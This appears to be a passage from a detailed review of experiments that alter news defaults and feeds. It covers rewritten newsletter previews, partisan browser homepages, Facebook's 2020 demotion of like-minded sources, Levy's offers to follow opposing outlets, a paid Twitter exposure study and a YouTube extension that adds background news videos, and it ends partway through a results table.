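Previews linked to an earlier story seemed to attract readers. The odds of a click were about 42 percent higher than for stories with the original wording, which would raise a typical reader's chance of clicking from 4 percent to about 5.6 percent. The result only just reached statistical significance. Previews based on favorite topics mainly drew readers further toward topics they already liked, which does little to broaden their reading.

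Even the 42 percent may not be due to the rewriting. The system added a link only when a story resembled one the reader had already opened, and people who have read about a flood are probably more likely to open the next flood story whatever its headline. Sun and colleagues adjusted for readers' interest in 14 broad topics, but a reader can care about one flood without caring about climate news in general. A fairer test would rewrite a random half of the stories that qualify for a link.

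### When the link is false

During a pilot, the system used a lower similarity threshold of 0.3. One rewritten preview connected the death of Virginia Giuffre, a prominent accuser of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, to a story the reader had opened about a leadership change at the convenience store chain 7-Eleven. The preview presented both as stories of "determination."

Each story may have been accurate on its own, but the connection between them was invented, and it turned a woman's death into something like a business profile. Sun and colleagues first set the threshold using ROUGE-L, a score for how much of the original wording survives in the rewrite, then raised it to 0.4 after finding that this separated the bad examples in the pilot from the good ones. As they acknowledge, such a score is an imperfect guide to quality; a rewrite can keep nearly every word of the original and still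 add a misleading comparison.

A higher threshold makes false links rarer, but it also leaves fewer stories to link, and only the linked previews seemed to work. Sun and colleagues suggest having a second model check the facts in each rewrite. That could catch the kind of changes people suspected in the rewritten MSNBC headlines, but it might have missed the problem in the 7-Eleven preview, because "determination" is a matter of judgment.

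Editors would struggle to check the rewrites. The system produced more than 2,200 of them in five weeks for 40 readers, whereas an editor who moves a story to the top has to approve only one headline for all readers. Because the evidence for rewriting is weak, a news service would do better to start by moving stories up the list.

### Did readers come to value variety?

Sun and colleagues suggest that balanced newsletters may lead people to value a mix of domestic and world news. Agreement that a newsletter should offer such a mix fell by about 14 percent over the experiment in the group with topic calibration only, but did not change in the other two groups. After the experiment, readers of balanced newsletters were also more likely to say they wanted the balance to continue.

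Only 28 of the 120 readers filled in any survey, about nine per group, and people who answer questions about a newsletter are probably the ones who like it. Readers with rewritten previews were 16.67 percent more likely to feel in control of their newsletter, which is one in six, so a single person's answer could account for the difference. Sun and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the surveys and call the results descriptive, but in their discussion they still describe a "normative shift" among readers, which 28 volunteers cannot establish.

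## Changing the default source of political news in two US elections

In two larger American experiments, researchers changed where people got their political news and then surveyed their opinions in detail. Around the 2018 midterm elections, researchers asked people to make a partisan news site their browser homepage. During the 2020 presidential election, Facebook showed some users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. In both cases, users kept seeing the new selection without making any further decision.

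### A partisan homepage in 2018

Andrew Guess, Pablo Barberá, Simon Munzert and JungHwan Yang describe the homepage experiment in *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021). They recruited 1,551 members of an online panel who had already installed software that recorded the websites they visited, according to Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021). The published study covers 1,037 people and more than 19 million web visits.

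Guess and colleagues asked a third of the participants to set their homepage to the conservative Fox News and another third to set it to the left-leaning HuffPost. The remaining third changed nothing. According to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions*, the researchers asked both groups to keep the new homepage for one month and to subscribe to newsletters affiliated with their site. They interviewed participants seven times between July 2018 and October 2019.

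People had to agree to the new homepage, so it began as a suggestion and then worked as a default. The default was not inclusive, because a single partisan outlet adds a missing viewpoint for some readers and gives others more of what they already read.

| Compared with the control group | HuffPost | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pages per day, first week | About 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Extra time per day, first week | Nearly 50 seconds | About 2 minutes |
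| Extra visits per day, eighth week | 0.4 | 3.7 |

Participants had previously spent just under 34 minutes a week on news sites. If they did not cut back elsewhere, the HuffPost homepage raised that by about a sixth and the Fox News homepage by about two-fifths. These are still small amounts of time for a page that opens with the browser. Some people may have ignored the request or soon changed back, and others may have clicked past the page.

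Although the request covered only a month, the increase in visits to Fox News was still present in the eighth week, probably because of inertia. Most of the HuffPost increase had disappeared by then. Princeton University calls the increase short-lived at both sites, which describes HuffPost better than Fox News.

### Knowledge, opinions and trust

Participants in both homepage groups became better at telling real recent events from ones the researchers had made up, regardless of which outlet they had. They therefore learned about recent events from a few extra minutes of news a week, even when the news was partisan.

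University of Illinois researchers and their co-authors found that changing the default news source had no major effects on participants' feelings about candidates or parties, their voting, or how polarized they thought the country was. The HuffPost group's views on immigration became more liberal over time, but Guess and colleagues found little evidence of a direct effect on opinions after adjusting for the number of comparisons they made. The adjustment matters because, when there are no real effects, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

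Trust in the mainstream media fell in both groups within weeks, and the difference was still detectable about a year later. Yang worries that people who distrust the mainstream press will turn to other sources and end up with different ideas of what is true. If this happened, more exposure would have moved people slightly from a bubble toward an echo chamber, in Nguyen's terms.

The extra reading does not easily explain such a lasting effect, because HuffPost added less than a minute a day. Partisan sites often criticize other media, and readers may remember a few such stories. The request itself could also have led people to think of news as partisan. A group with a nonpartisan homepage would have helped separate these explanations. Guess suggests that platforms could use the same technique to promote authoritative, nonpartisan sources. This could plausibly increase visits to those sources,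 but the experiment did not test how such a homepage would affect trust.

### Readers who got the other side's outlet

Guess and colleagues assigned the outlets without regard to politics, so each homepage group included both supporters and opponents of its outlet, and the averages above combine their responses. If the Fox News homepage had made conservatives more conservative and liberals more liberal, the average could have stayed near zero. Each group had about 346 people, with perhaps 150 from each party, so the experiment could have missed fairly large reactions of this kind.

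*Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested whether extreme news sites make people on the other political side more hostile. Exposure had no meaningful effect on people's belief that the other side wanted to harm the country, their opposition to political compromise, or their trust in key institutions. It therefore seems rare for opposed sources to make people either more or less hostile.

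Much greater exposure to a different source did change some opinions. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for about a month. These viewers remained firmly conservative, but they became more supportive of voting by mail, less likely to believe that Joe Biden wanted to eliminate all police funding, and less positive about Donald Trump.

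Broockman and Kalla write in EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they suspected partisan channels of leaving out stories that embarrass their own side, so that viewers learn a biased set of facts. They call this "partisan coverage filtering," and it resembles Nguyen's epistemic bubble. The viewers in the experiment did respond to what they had been missing. But the effect depended on continued exposure, as it did on Spotify, and two months after the experiment most of them had given up CNN and the changes in opinion had faded.

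People who were paid to watch CNN gave it far more attention than people whose homepage was changed gave to the new source. A service that changes a default can rarely count on hours of viewing, so the CNN result is better read as an upper limit on what such a service might achieve.

### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook in 2020

The Facebook experiment had more than 20 times as many participants. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how one-sided the platform was. An internal Facebook model scored every adult American user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). Pages (public profiles for organizations or public figures) and groups each got the average score of their audience. Friends, Pages and groups counted as like-minded sources if they were on the user's own side and as cross-cutting sources if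 they were on the opposite side. Sources that scored between 0.4 and 0.6 counted as neither.

In the summer of 2020, the median Facebook user in the United States got 50.4 percent of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users, or some 48 million of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the country, got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw.

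Facebook invited people through a notice at the top of their feeds, and 23,377 users agreed to take part and completed at least one survey after the election. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of these users. Participants did not know which half they were in. Nyhan and colleagues included nonpolitical posts because these can also signal which political side a person is on. They demoted posts as strongly as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

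| Posts seen on a typical day | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 (53.7%) | 92 (36.2%) |
| Cross-cutting | About 55 (20.7%) | About 71 (27.9%) |
| Neither | About 68 (25.6%) | About 92 (35.9%) |
| Total | 267 | 255 |

Facebook removed about 51 like-minded posts a day. It replaced about 16 of them with cross-cutting posts and 23 with posts from sources in neither camp, and did not replace the other 12 or so. Such a feed draws mostly on accounts the user already follows, few of which are on the other side. Demoting like-minded sources therefore increased political variety less than the fall in like-minded posts suggests.

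The share of uncivil posts in the feeds also fell, from 3.15 to 2.81 percent, and the share of posts from accounts that Facebook had repeatedly caught posting misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. Like-minded sources had evidently supplied a disproportionate share of both kinds of post.

### What users did with the new mix

Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly, with an estimated fall of 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.004). What people clicked on and shared changed more. The effects below are in standard deviations.

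| Engagement | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Total clicks, likes and reactions | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Total comments and reshares | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Clicks, likes and reactions per post seen | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Comments and reshares per post seen | +0.13 | −0.02 |

People saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, so they engaged less with those sources in total, but they were more likely to respond to each post they saw. They engaged more with cross-cutting sources in total but were less likely to respond to each post. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot fully counteract people's tendency to seek out congenial material.

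The ranking could produce the same pattern without any such tendency. Suppose Facebook has ten posts from a user's like-minded friends and predicts that the user will respond to the highest-ranked half the time and to the lowest-ranked almost never. If demotion removes the bottom four, the response rate for the remaining six is higher than it was for all ten. The added cross-cutting posts come from further down the list, like the images Pinterest added, so a lower response rate for them doesn't necessarily mean that users dislike the other side.

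### What the null result rules out

Nyhan and colleagues specified eight attitude measures before they saw the data, and none changed significantly. The measures included affective polarization, extremity of political views, opinions on issues, evaluations of candidates, beliefs about election fraud and respect for election norms. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for vote choice and views of the candidates, was 0.056 standard deviations toward greater partisan consistency, which critics of echo chambers would hope to reduce.

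A result that is not significant may mean that nothing happened or that the experiment was too small to see it. The margin of error tells them apart. For two groups of *n* people each, and an outcome measured in standard deviations, the 95 percent margin on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(2/*n*)

The margin is 0.15 with the 346 people per group in the homepage experiment and 0.03 with the nearly 11,700 per group in the Facebook study. Adjusting statistically for people's earlier answers can narrow these margins. The Facebook researchers also gave some participants more weight than others to make the sample resemble all eligible users, which usually widens the margins.

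They then ran equivalence tests, which assume that an effect is at least a certain size, rather than zero as is usual, and check whether the data contradict this. For the seven near-zero measures, they could reject effects larger than 0.1 in either direction. The bounds for the eighth measure were 0.001 and 0.111, so they report that the results as a whole rule out effects of 0.12 or more.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 45th percentile. The experiment therefore rules out that seeing a third fewer like-minded posts for three months noticeably calms the average user. This finding is much stronger than the "no significant difference" between the small groups in the Swiss news app.

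This result does not rule out larger effects from a stronger intervention. Facebook cut the share of like-minded posts by 17.5 percentage points, from 53.7%. If effects grew in proportion, removing all like-minded posts could have three times the effect, and the upper bound would be 0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.12. The average could also hide strong reactions in a few users, since a change of a full standard deviation in one user out of 20 would raise it by only 0.05. Nyhan and colleagues looked for such groups in 272 planned comparisons by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and earlier exposure. None was significant after correction, so any strongly affected minority would have to be spread across all of these categories.

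### Why attitudes may not have moved

Politics was a small part of what Facebook changed. If political posts made up 6.9 percent of the 51 posts removed each day, the average participant lost three or four political posts a day. The rest were things like holiday photographs and birthday wishes from friends who voted the same way. People also continued to hear about the election from television, family and other websites. Nyhan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their result. It also limits what the result shows, because the experiment changed participants' Facebook feeds but not their surroundings. If Facebook changed everyone's feed, friends would also have different things to tell one another, and publishers might write differently. An experiment on scattered individuals cannot measure those effects.

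The timing may also have mattered, because most Americans had firm views of Trump and Biden by late September 2020. The researchers acknowledge that persuasion is especially hard in a contentious presidential campaign. A technical fault also let more like-minded posts through on November 3, election day, and the day before, but it was too brief to explain three months of null results.

Critics can also object that three months could not undo years of one-sided feeds. Nyhan and colleagues agree that their design cannot capture cumulative effects, and they call for longer experiments and tests on new users. They add that the results did not vary with age or with how long people had been on Facebook. This only partly answers the objection, because newcomers to Facebook may have spent years among like-minded people elsewhere.

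They also note that they only reduced like-minded posts, because they considered it unethical to increase them. Adding such posts might increase polarization more than removing them reduces it. The 2025 recommender experiments in Germany and the United States give some support to this, because moderates there became more polarized when the system favored their own side. If adding does have the larger effect, a service would probably do more to limit polarization by not creating a filter bubble than by dismantling one.

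Another weakness is that the researchers judged posts by who shared them, not by their content. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the slant of about a million articles that the leading American outlets published in 2019. They argue that scores for whole outlets can hide like-minded reading. For example, a conservative who opens only the conservative columns in a centrist newspaper would seem to read balanced news if slant were measured by outlet. Similarly, some posts that replaced like-minded ones on Facebook may have come from a neutral source but still matched the user's views.

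### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

The Facebook experiment was one of several studies by academics working with researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta had no right to block publication and did not pay the academics. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, Guess, who worked on all of the studies, describes two companion experiments, neither of which changed political attitudes. One removed reshared posts from feeds, and the other put feeds in chronological order.

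The chronological experiment found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in Facebook's ordinary feed than in a chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged the experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointing out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed's ranking around the election. The changes were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper reporting the experiment did not mention them. Using another set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 percent from election day until early March.

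Election day came a little before the midpoint of the experiment. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 percent drop from then on, the usual algorithm's advantage over a chronological feed would, by a rough calculation, have been 32 percent without them instead of 41. Bagchi and colleagues caution that the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and that their periods do not match exactly. They also note that a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the drop.

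The companion paper already included a warning that its results might differ under another ranking system. Courthouse News reports that *Science*, which published the paper, later ran an editorial on the criticism and a response from the original researchers. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly disclosed changing its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed this widely. Meta said it had been open about the measures.

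The criticism weakens the like-minded experiment less. A chronological feed ignores Facebook's ranking, so the emergency changes would have affected only the ranked side of the comparison between chronological and ranked feeds. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, both groups had ranked feeds and the changes should have reached both, so the comparison between them remains fair. But like-minded posts may have contained less misinformation than usual during the experiment, in which case removing them would have had less benefit.

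Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms and independent researchers to have access to the data. Although researchers register their plans in advance, platforms can change their algorithms in the middle of a study without telling anyone. A company that knew it was being studied could even improve its feed temporarily to look better.

Even with full disclosure, nobody could repeat the 2020 experiments today. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the studies were already outdated when they appeared in 2023, because Facebook and Instagram had changed so much. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents one such change. With less news in the feed, cutting like-minded sources would probably remove even fewer political posts than in 2020. A larger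 effect on attitudes therefore seems unlikely, unless the remaining posts have become more partisan.

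## Offering Facebook users outlets from the other side

Ro'ee Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) tested a suggestion that people could refuse, whereas participants in Facebook's 2020 experiment had no say in which posts moved down their feeds. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited American adults through Facebook advertisements, and 37,494 of them completed a survey. Near the end, a randomly chosen third saw four liberal news outlets, each with a button to follow it on Facebook. Another third saw four conservative outlets, and the rest saw none.

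The main liberal outlets were HuffPost, MSNBC, The New York Times and Slate, and the main conservative outlets were Fox News, National Review, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Times. Levy replaced any outlet a participant already followed. He told participants in the survey that following the outlets could expose people to new perspectives, but he did not pay them to do so. Facebook's algorithm then selected which of the outlets' posts appeared in the feed, as it does for any page a user follows.

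### Who accepted

Of the 12,126 people offered cross-cutting outlets, 5,791 (48 percent) followed at least one. Of the 12,100 offered like-minded outlets, 7,115 (59 percent) did. Hardly anyone would have followed these outlets unprompted. In the group without an offer, 0.5 percent followed one of the liberal outlets in the next two weeks, and 0.2 percent one of the conservative ones.

About 54 percent of liberals accepted outlets from the other side, compared with 35 percent of conservatives. But liberals mostly chose The Wall Street Journal over Fox News, which is much further from the center. In general, people preferred outlets they knew and considered moderate. This fits Pollock's argument that people get more from sources just beyond their usual range.

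The acceptance rates are probably higher than a service could expect from a prompt in the feed. Nearly a million people saw Levy's advertisements, and only about 4 percent of them finished the survey. Those who did had already spent several minutes answering questions about politics and news.

### From following to reading

Levy could track what 1,835 people did next because they had installed a browser extension before they saw any offer. The extension recorded the posts on their screens and the news sites they visited. It did not cover phones, so the true numbers of posts and visits are higher.

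| Average per person, first two weeks | Cross-cutting outlets | Like-minded outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Posts seen without an offer | 2.8 | 22.6 |
| Extra posts seen after an offer | 31 | 64 |
| Site visits without an offer | 1.7 | 13.2 |
| Extra site visits after an offer | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Extra visits per 100 extra posts | About 4 | About 4 |

People who received no offer saw 2,335 posts of all kinds in those two weeks, so 31 more posts was a small addition. Visits to the cross-cutting outlets' sites still rose by 79 percent, because such visits had been rare.

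The last row suggests that cross-cutting outlets gained fewer visits because people saw fewer of their posts, not because they ignored the ones they saw. Levy also found that people were as likely to click on a link from a newly followed outlet as on other news links at the same place in the feed. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, users responded less often to each cross-cutting post. One likely reason is that Levy's participants had chosen the outlets themselves.

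Of every 1,000 people offered cross-cutting outlets, about 480 follow at least one. The figures for posts and visits need adjusting because 76 percent of people with the extension accepted an offer of either kind, compared with 53 percent of all participants. If followers in both groups behaved alike, the 480 would see about 21,600 extra posts in two weeks, or 45 each, and make about 930 extra visits to the outlets' sites.

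How many of them become readers depends on how the visits are spread, and Levy reports only the average. About 230 of the original 1,000 would be readers if each reader made four extra visits, or about 90 if each made ten. The same calculation for like-minded outlets gives 590 followers, about 45,000 extra posts and 1,900 extra visits.

Participants did not offset the change by dropping similar outlets elsewhere. Offering some people liberal outlets and others conservative ones moved the political slant of their news reading apart by 14 percent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. The effect shrank over the first six weeks but was still detectable after twelve. By then the accepted outlets had become a default, like the partisan homepages, and many people had probably forgotten the offer, since only 40 percent said in a later survey that they remembered what they had followed.

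People also shared about twice as many posts from the cross-cutting outlets as they would have otherwise, though the numbers were tiny. These posts did not always express the other side's politics. Some conservatives, for example, shared HuffPost articles about parenting. Of the posts liberals shared from the liberal outlets, 68 percent mentioned a political subject, compared with 41 percent of those conservatives shared from the same outlets.

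### How the ranking undid part of the choice

Following an outlet only makes its posts eligible for the feed. Levy therefore split the number of posts a person saw from the suggested outlets into three factors:

posts seen = *S* × *A* × *U*

Here *S* is the number of suggested outlets the user followed, *A* is the share of the feed that each followed outlet received, and *U* is the total number of posts the user saw. *S* reflects the user's choice, and *A* reflects the algorithm.

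| | Cross-cutting outlets | Like-minded outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets followed (*S*) | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| Share of the feed per outlet (*A*) | 0.97% | 1.43% |
| All posts seen in two weeks (*U*) | 2,043 | 2,292 |
| Posts seen from the outlets | 30 | 67 |

Each cross-cutting outlet took up about a third less of the feed than a like-minded one, even though the user had asked for both. Raising its share to the like-minded outlet's 1.43 percent, with the other factors unchanged, would add 14 posts and close 40 percent of the gap in posts seen. Following as many cross-cutting outlets as like-minded ones would add 10 posts (27 percent), and equal Facebook use would add 4 (10 percent). The remaining 23 percent comes from the factors multiplying one another.

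A simple comparison of people who follow different outlets would not have revealed this. Someone who seeks out an outlet from the other side probably wants to read it, so the algorithm may show it often. In fact, among people who received no offer, feeds were no more like-minded than the outlets they followed.

Levy got around the problem by using the random offer. Offering cross-cutting outlets led users to follow 1.54 more of them on average and raised the outlets' combined share of the feed by about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the 0.97 points per outlet. Because the offer was random, this result does not depend on who would have sought out the outlets unprompted. It could still depend on who accepts, but it barely changed when Levy adjusted for differences between those who accepted and those who did not.

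The algorithm's part also includes the user's behavior, since Facebook predicted people's interests from what they clicked, who their friends were and which pages they followed. People saw 106 percent more posts from like-minded outlets than from cross-cutting ones in the first week and 140 percent more in the second, so the system may have learned from their reactions, though the gap was already large at the start. Levy does not claim that Facebook deliberately ranked posts by politics.

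Democrats outnumbered Republicans three to one among people with the extension, so "cross-cutting" usually meant conservative outlets, and the ranking gap came mainly from liberals. Conservative outlets may have appeared less in the feed for other reasons, such as posting less often. When Levy weighted the sample to resemble the American population, the total gap in exposure shrank but remained substantial.

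### Feelings changed slightly, opinions did not

About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Twenty questions covered political figures and issues in the news, such as gun control and the investigation into Russian interference. Compared with the offer of liberal outlets, the offer of conservative ones moved opinions 0.005 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval excludes an effect larger than 0.8 percent of the gap between liberals and conservatives.

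Offering people cross-cutting outlets left affective polarization slightly lower than offering them like-minded ones. Levy combined five measures into an index, including how warmly people felt toward each party and how hard they found it to see things from its point of view. The difference on this index was 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 among people who accepted the offer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth toward one party and the other was 0.58 degrees smaller, or 0.96 among those who accepted. Between 1996 and 2016, that gap had grown by 4 to 11 degrees, depending on the survey sample.

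The 2020 experiment does not contradict this result, since Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out an effect as small as 0.03. But their findings cast doubt on Levy's projection that a feed with equal shares of like-minded and cross-cutting news would narrow the gap in warmth by almost 4 degrees. In 2020, Facebook raised cross-cutting posts from 28 to 44 percent of posts from the two kinds of source, with no measurable effect. The comparison is rough because many of those posts were not news.

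It is also unclear which offer caused the difference in hostility. Compared with people who got no offer, those offered cross-cutting outlets became less hostile and those offered like-minded outlets hardly changed. But people without an offer were more likely to answer the second survey (49 percent, compared with 46 percent), which makes this comparison less reliable. After Levy weighted the sample to match the population, the difference between the two offers stayed at 0.03 but was no longer statistically significant. In this weighted sample, more than half of the difference came from like-minded outlets making people more hostile.

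Levy suggests that people may come to find the other party more reasonable without agreeing with it. In this model, a person's opinion of a policy is

Σ *w*ₖ*θ*ₖ

where *θ*ₖ is what the person believes about each consequence of the policy and *w*ₖ is how much that consequence matters to them. Hostility depends on the distance between the party's actual position and the position it should hold, given the party's priorities and the person's beliefs about the facts.

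Suppose a liberal cares only about a climate bill's effect on emissions, which she rates at +1, and believes it will also lower prices, which she rates at +0.5. She would then expect a party that cares only about prices to support the bill at +0.5. If the party opposes it at −0.5, the distance between the position she expects and the one it takes is 1, and the party looks dishonest or foolish to her. She then reads in a conservative newspaper that prices will rise, and lowers her price rating to −0.3. Her own opinion of the bill is still +1, but she now expects the party to oppose it, so the distance falls to 0.2 and the party's position makes sense to her.

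The survey gives this explanation some support. People's attitudes changed toward the opposing party but not toward their own, and the largest change was in how hard they found it to see each party's point of view. But Levy found little effect on knowledge of recent events and no significant change in people's estimates of how extreme each party was.

### Paying people to follow the other side on Twitter

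*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports a much less encouraging result from an experiment on Twitter. In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post.

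The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages. Sixty-five percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans accepted the offer.

Republicans who got the offer became more conservative by an average of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.21. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance. Researchers call it a backfire effect when exposure to opposing views strengthens the views people already hold.

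Bail and colleagues report larger effects among Republicans who paid closer attention, up to 0.60 points for the 53 who answered every question correctly. The increase comes mostly from the method, which assumes that the whole effect came from the attentive people and divides the group average by their share of the group. For example, an average of 0.12 among 316 Republicans becomes 0.31 if it all came from 121 of them. The estimates would rise even if attention made no difference, so they are weak evidence that more exposure causes more backlash.

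| | Levy | Bail and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook, 2018 | Twitter, 2017 |
| What people followed | Up to four news outlets, named in advance | One account retweeting mostly partisan voices, contents not disclosed |
| Payment for following | None | $11, plus up to $18 for weekly surveys |
| Amount | About 31 extra posts in two weeks | 24 retweets a day for a month |
| Political opinions | No detectable change | Republicans more conservative, no clear change among Democrats |
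| Feelings toward the other party | Slightly less hostile than with like-minded outlets | Not among the main results |

Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Levy emphasizes that politicians and commentators may annoy people more than news outlets do, and that payment keeps people reading what they would otherwise avoid. In Levy's experiment, a conservative who cannot stand MSNBC would have declined to follow it. Levy also notes that Bail and colleagues asked participants to turn off Twitter's ranking algorithm, so it could not filter out unwelcome messages as Facebook's could.

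Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the backlash. The liberal account also exposed Republicans to more women and members of ethnic minorities, and to more politics in general, so opposing arguments may not have been the cause. The researchers also accept that people might ignore such messages if they were not paid to read them.

### Does opposing content usually backfire?

Most of the later evidence suggests that exposure to news from the other side does not cause a backlash. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few such effects, even though its sources were more extreme than most of Levy's. Levy also checked liberals and conservatives separately and found no evidence of a backlash in either group.

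People's views can shift toward opposing content even when it makes them angry. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) combined a Facebook experiment that reached about a million users with a survey experiment that tested the same posts and real comments. In the survey, critical comments below an organization's posts made people's views of the organization and its issues less progressive and cut donations by 7.2 percent. These effects did not differ significantly between the parties, but the comments made Democrats angrier and less curious than Republicans. The result is consistent with Bail and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary people might be more persuasive than political elites.

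Hostility may affect people's feelings toward the other party more than disagreement does. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people. One group saw 91 percent fewer posts expressing hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and another saw 23 percent more. These changes altered people's feelings toward the other party. A service that suggests outlets from the other side therefore has reason to consider their tone as well as their politics.

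Some studies do find a backlash. Arceneaux and colleagues (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship*, showed political tweets to 803 American teenagers and 1,000 adults. Opposing and partisan messages moved both groups away from the view expressed. *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* found that reminders of a common enemy made Republicans less willing to learn from Democrats, and it cites other work in which backlash was stronger among Republicans. However, that experiment tested the effect of an outside threat, not of following sources from the other side.

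Overall, the evidence favors Levy's account for news outlets that people choose to follow. These experiments don't show whether partisan voices, payment or the number of messages caused the backlash on Twitter, because none of them varied the three separately.

### Making an accepted suggestion count

Levy's experiment shows that a suggestion can fail after the user accepts it. The difference between cross-cutting and like-minded outlets was fairly modest in acceptances but more than twofold in the feed, so a designer who counts only acceptances would underestimate it.

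If Facebook had given each followed outlet the same share of the feed, and people had kept visiting at the same rate per post, offering users outlets from the other side would have produced nearly 50% more extra visits. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the algorithm tends to leave out the posts it predicts people will like least.

When a user accepts a suggested source, the service could treat that as an instruction to show it and reserve some space for its posts during the first few weeks. Users would then have time to judge the source before the system adjusted how often it appeared. The service could also track how many posts people see from each source they agreed to follow, and compare the numbers for like-minded and cross-cutting sources.

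Changing the ranking would achieve little without suggesting outlets to users, because so few people follow outlets from the other side unprompted. The alternative is to insert such sources into users' feeds without asking, as one of the feeds tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) did with news.

Companies may hesitate to do either. People offered cross-cutting outlets saw 11 percent fewer posts in total than people offered like-minded ones, which suggests that they used Facebook less. The evidence for this drop is weak, since the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. But if the drop is real, an algorithm designed to maximize time on the site will tend to push the cross-cutting outlets that users accepted back out of their feeds.

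## Adding news from varied outlets to YouTube, Facebook, X and Reddit

Levy's participants had to accept an outlet before they could see its posts in their feeds, and people who care little about politics may never accept one. Their feeds often contain hardly any news to balance. Nieman Lab calls YouTube one of the world's most significant platforms for news, but describes its pull toward entertainment as inevitable.

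In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024), Yu, Haroon and colleagues distinguish two biases in recommendations. With "interest bias", a football fan gets almost only football videos, whatever the politics of the few news videos that come through, while with ideological bias, partisans get mostly news that agrees with them. The researchers' remedy for both was to add news from outlets with different leanings.

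### Changing what YouTube learns from

Yu and colleagues wrote a Chrome extension that changed the viewing history YouTube's algorithm learns from, because they could not change the algorithm itself. The extension played news videos in a background tab. YouTube counted these videos as watched and recommended more news. Once installed, the extension changed the user's default recommendations without YouTube's help.

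An earlier project, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), used more elaborate software, which monitored a user's recommendations for political slant and was trained to identify the type of video that would reduce the slant most. The software worked less well for right-leaning users, who may start further from balance. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, automated accounts with a far-left viewing history got a right-wing video as their first recommendation about 16 percent of the time, while accounts with a far-right history got a left-wing video about 8 percent of the time.

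Yu and colleagues used a fixed mix instead. They chose outlets using ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose trained raters score news sources for reliability and political bias. They kept 39 outlets that had YouTube channels and scored above 40 for reliability and between −18 and 18 for bias, which excludes strongly partisan outlets on both sides. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel.

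The researchers first tested how many news videos it would take to change an account's recommendations, using 8,600 automated accounts. Each account replayed the viewing history of one of 215 American adults, then played some news videos, and the researchers compared the share of news in its recommendations before and after. A single news video raised that share by 27 percent, five raised it by 54 percent, and twenty nearly tripled it. Randomly chosen videos worked better than a channel's most popular ones.

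The share of news videos in an account's watch history mattered more than their number. Five news videos added to a history of 50 make up about a tenth of the total, but a real user keeps watching other videos, so that share would soon shrink. The final version therefore played one news video every ten minutes while the browser was open, chosen at random from those the outlets had posted in the past 48 hours.

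### What YouTube users saw and watched

The trial with real users ran from November 2022 to January 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week. For the first week the extension only recorded what they saw and watched. For the next two weeks it played background videos for one group and showed another group a banner about the benefits of news, with a button that led to YouTube's news section. A control group got neither. In the fourth week the extension again only recorded everyone's activity.

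| Group | News among recommendations, week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | News among videos watched, week 1 | Weeks 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
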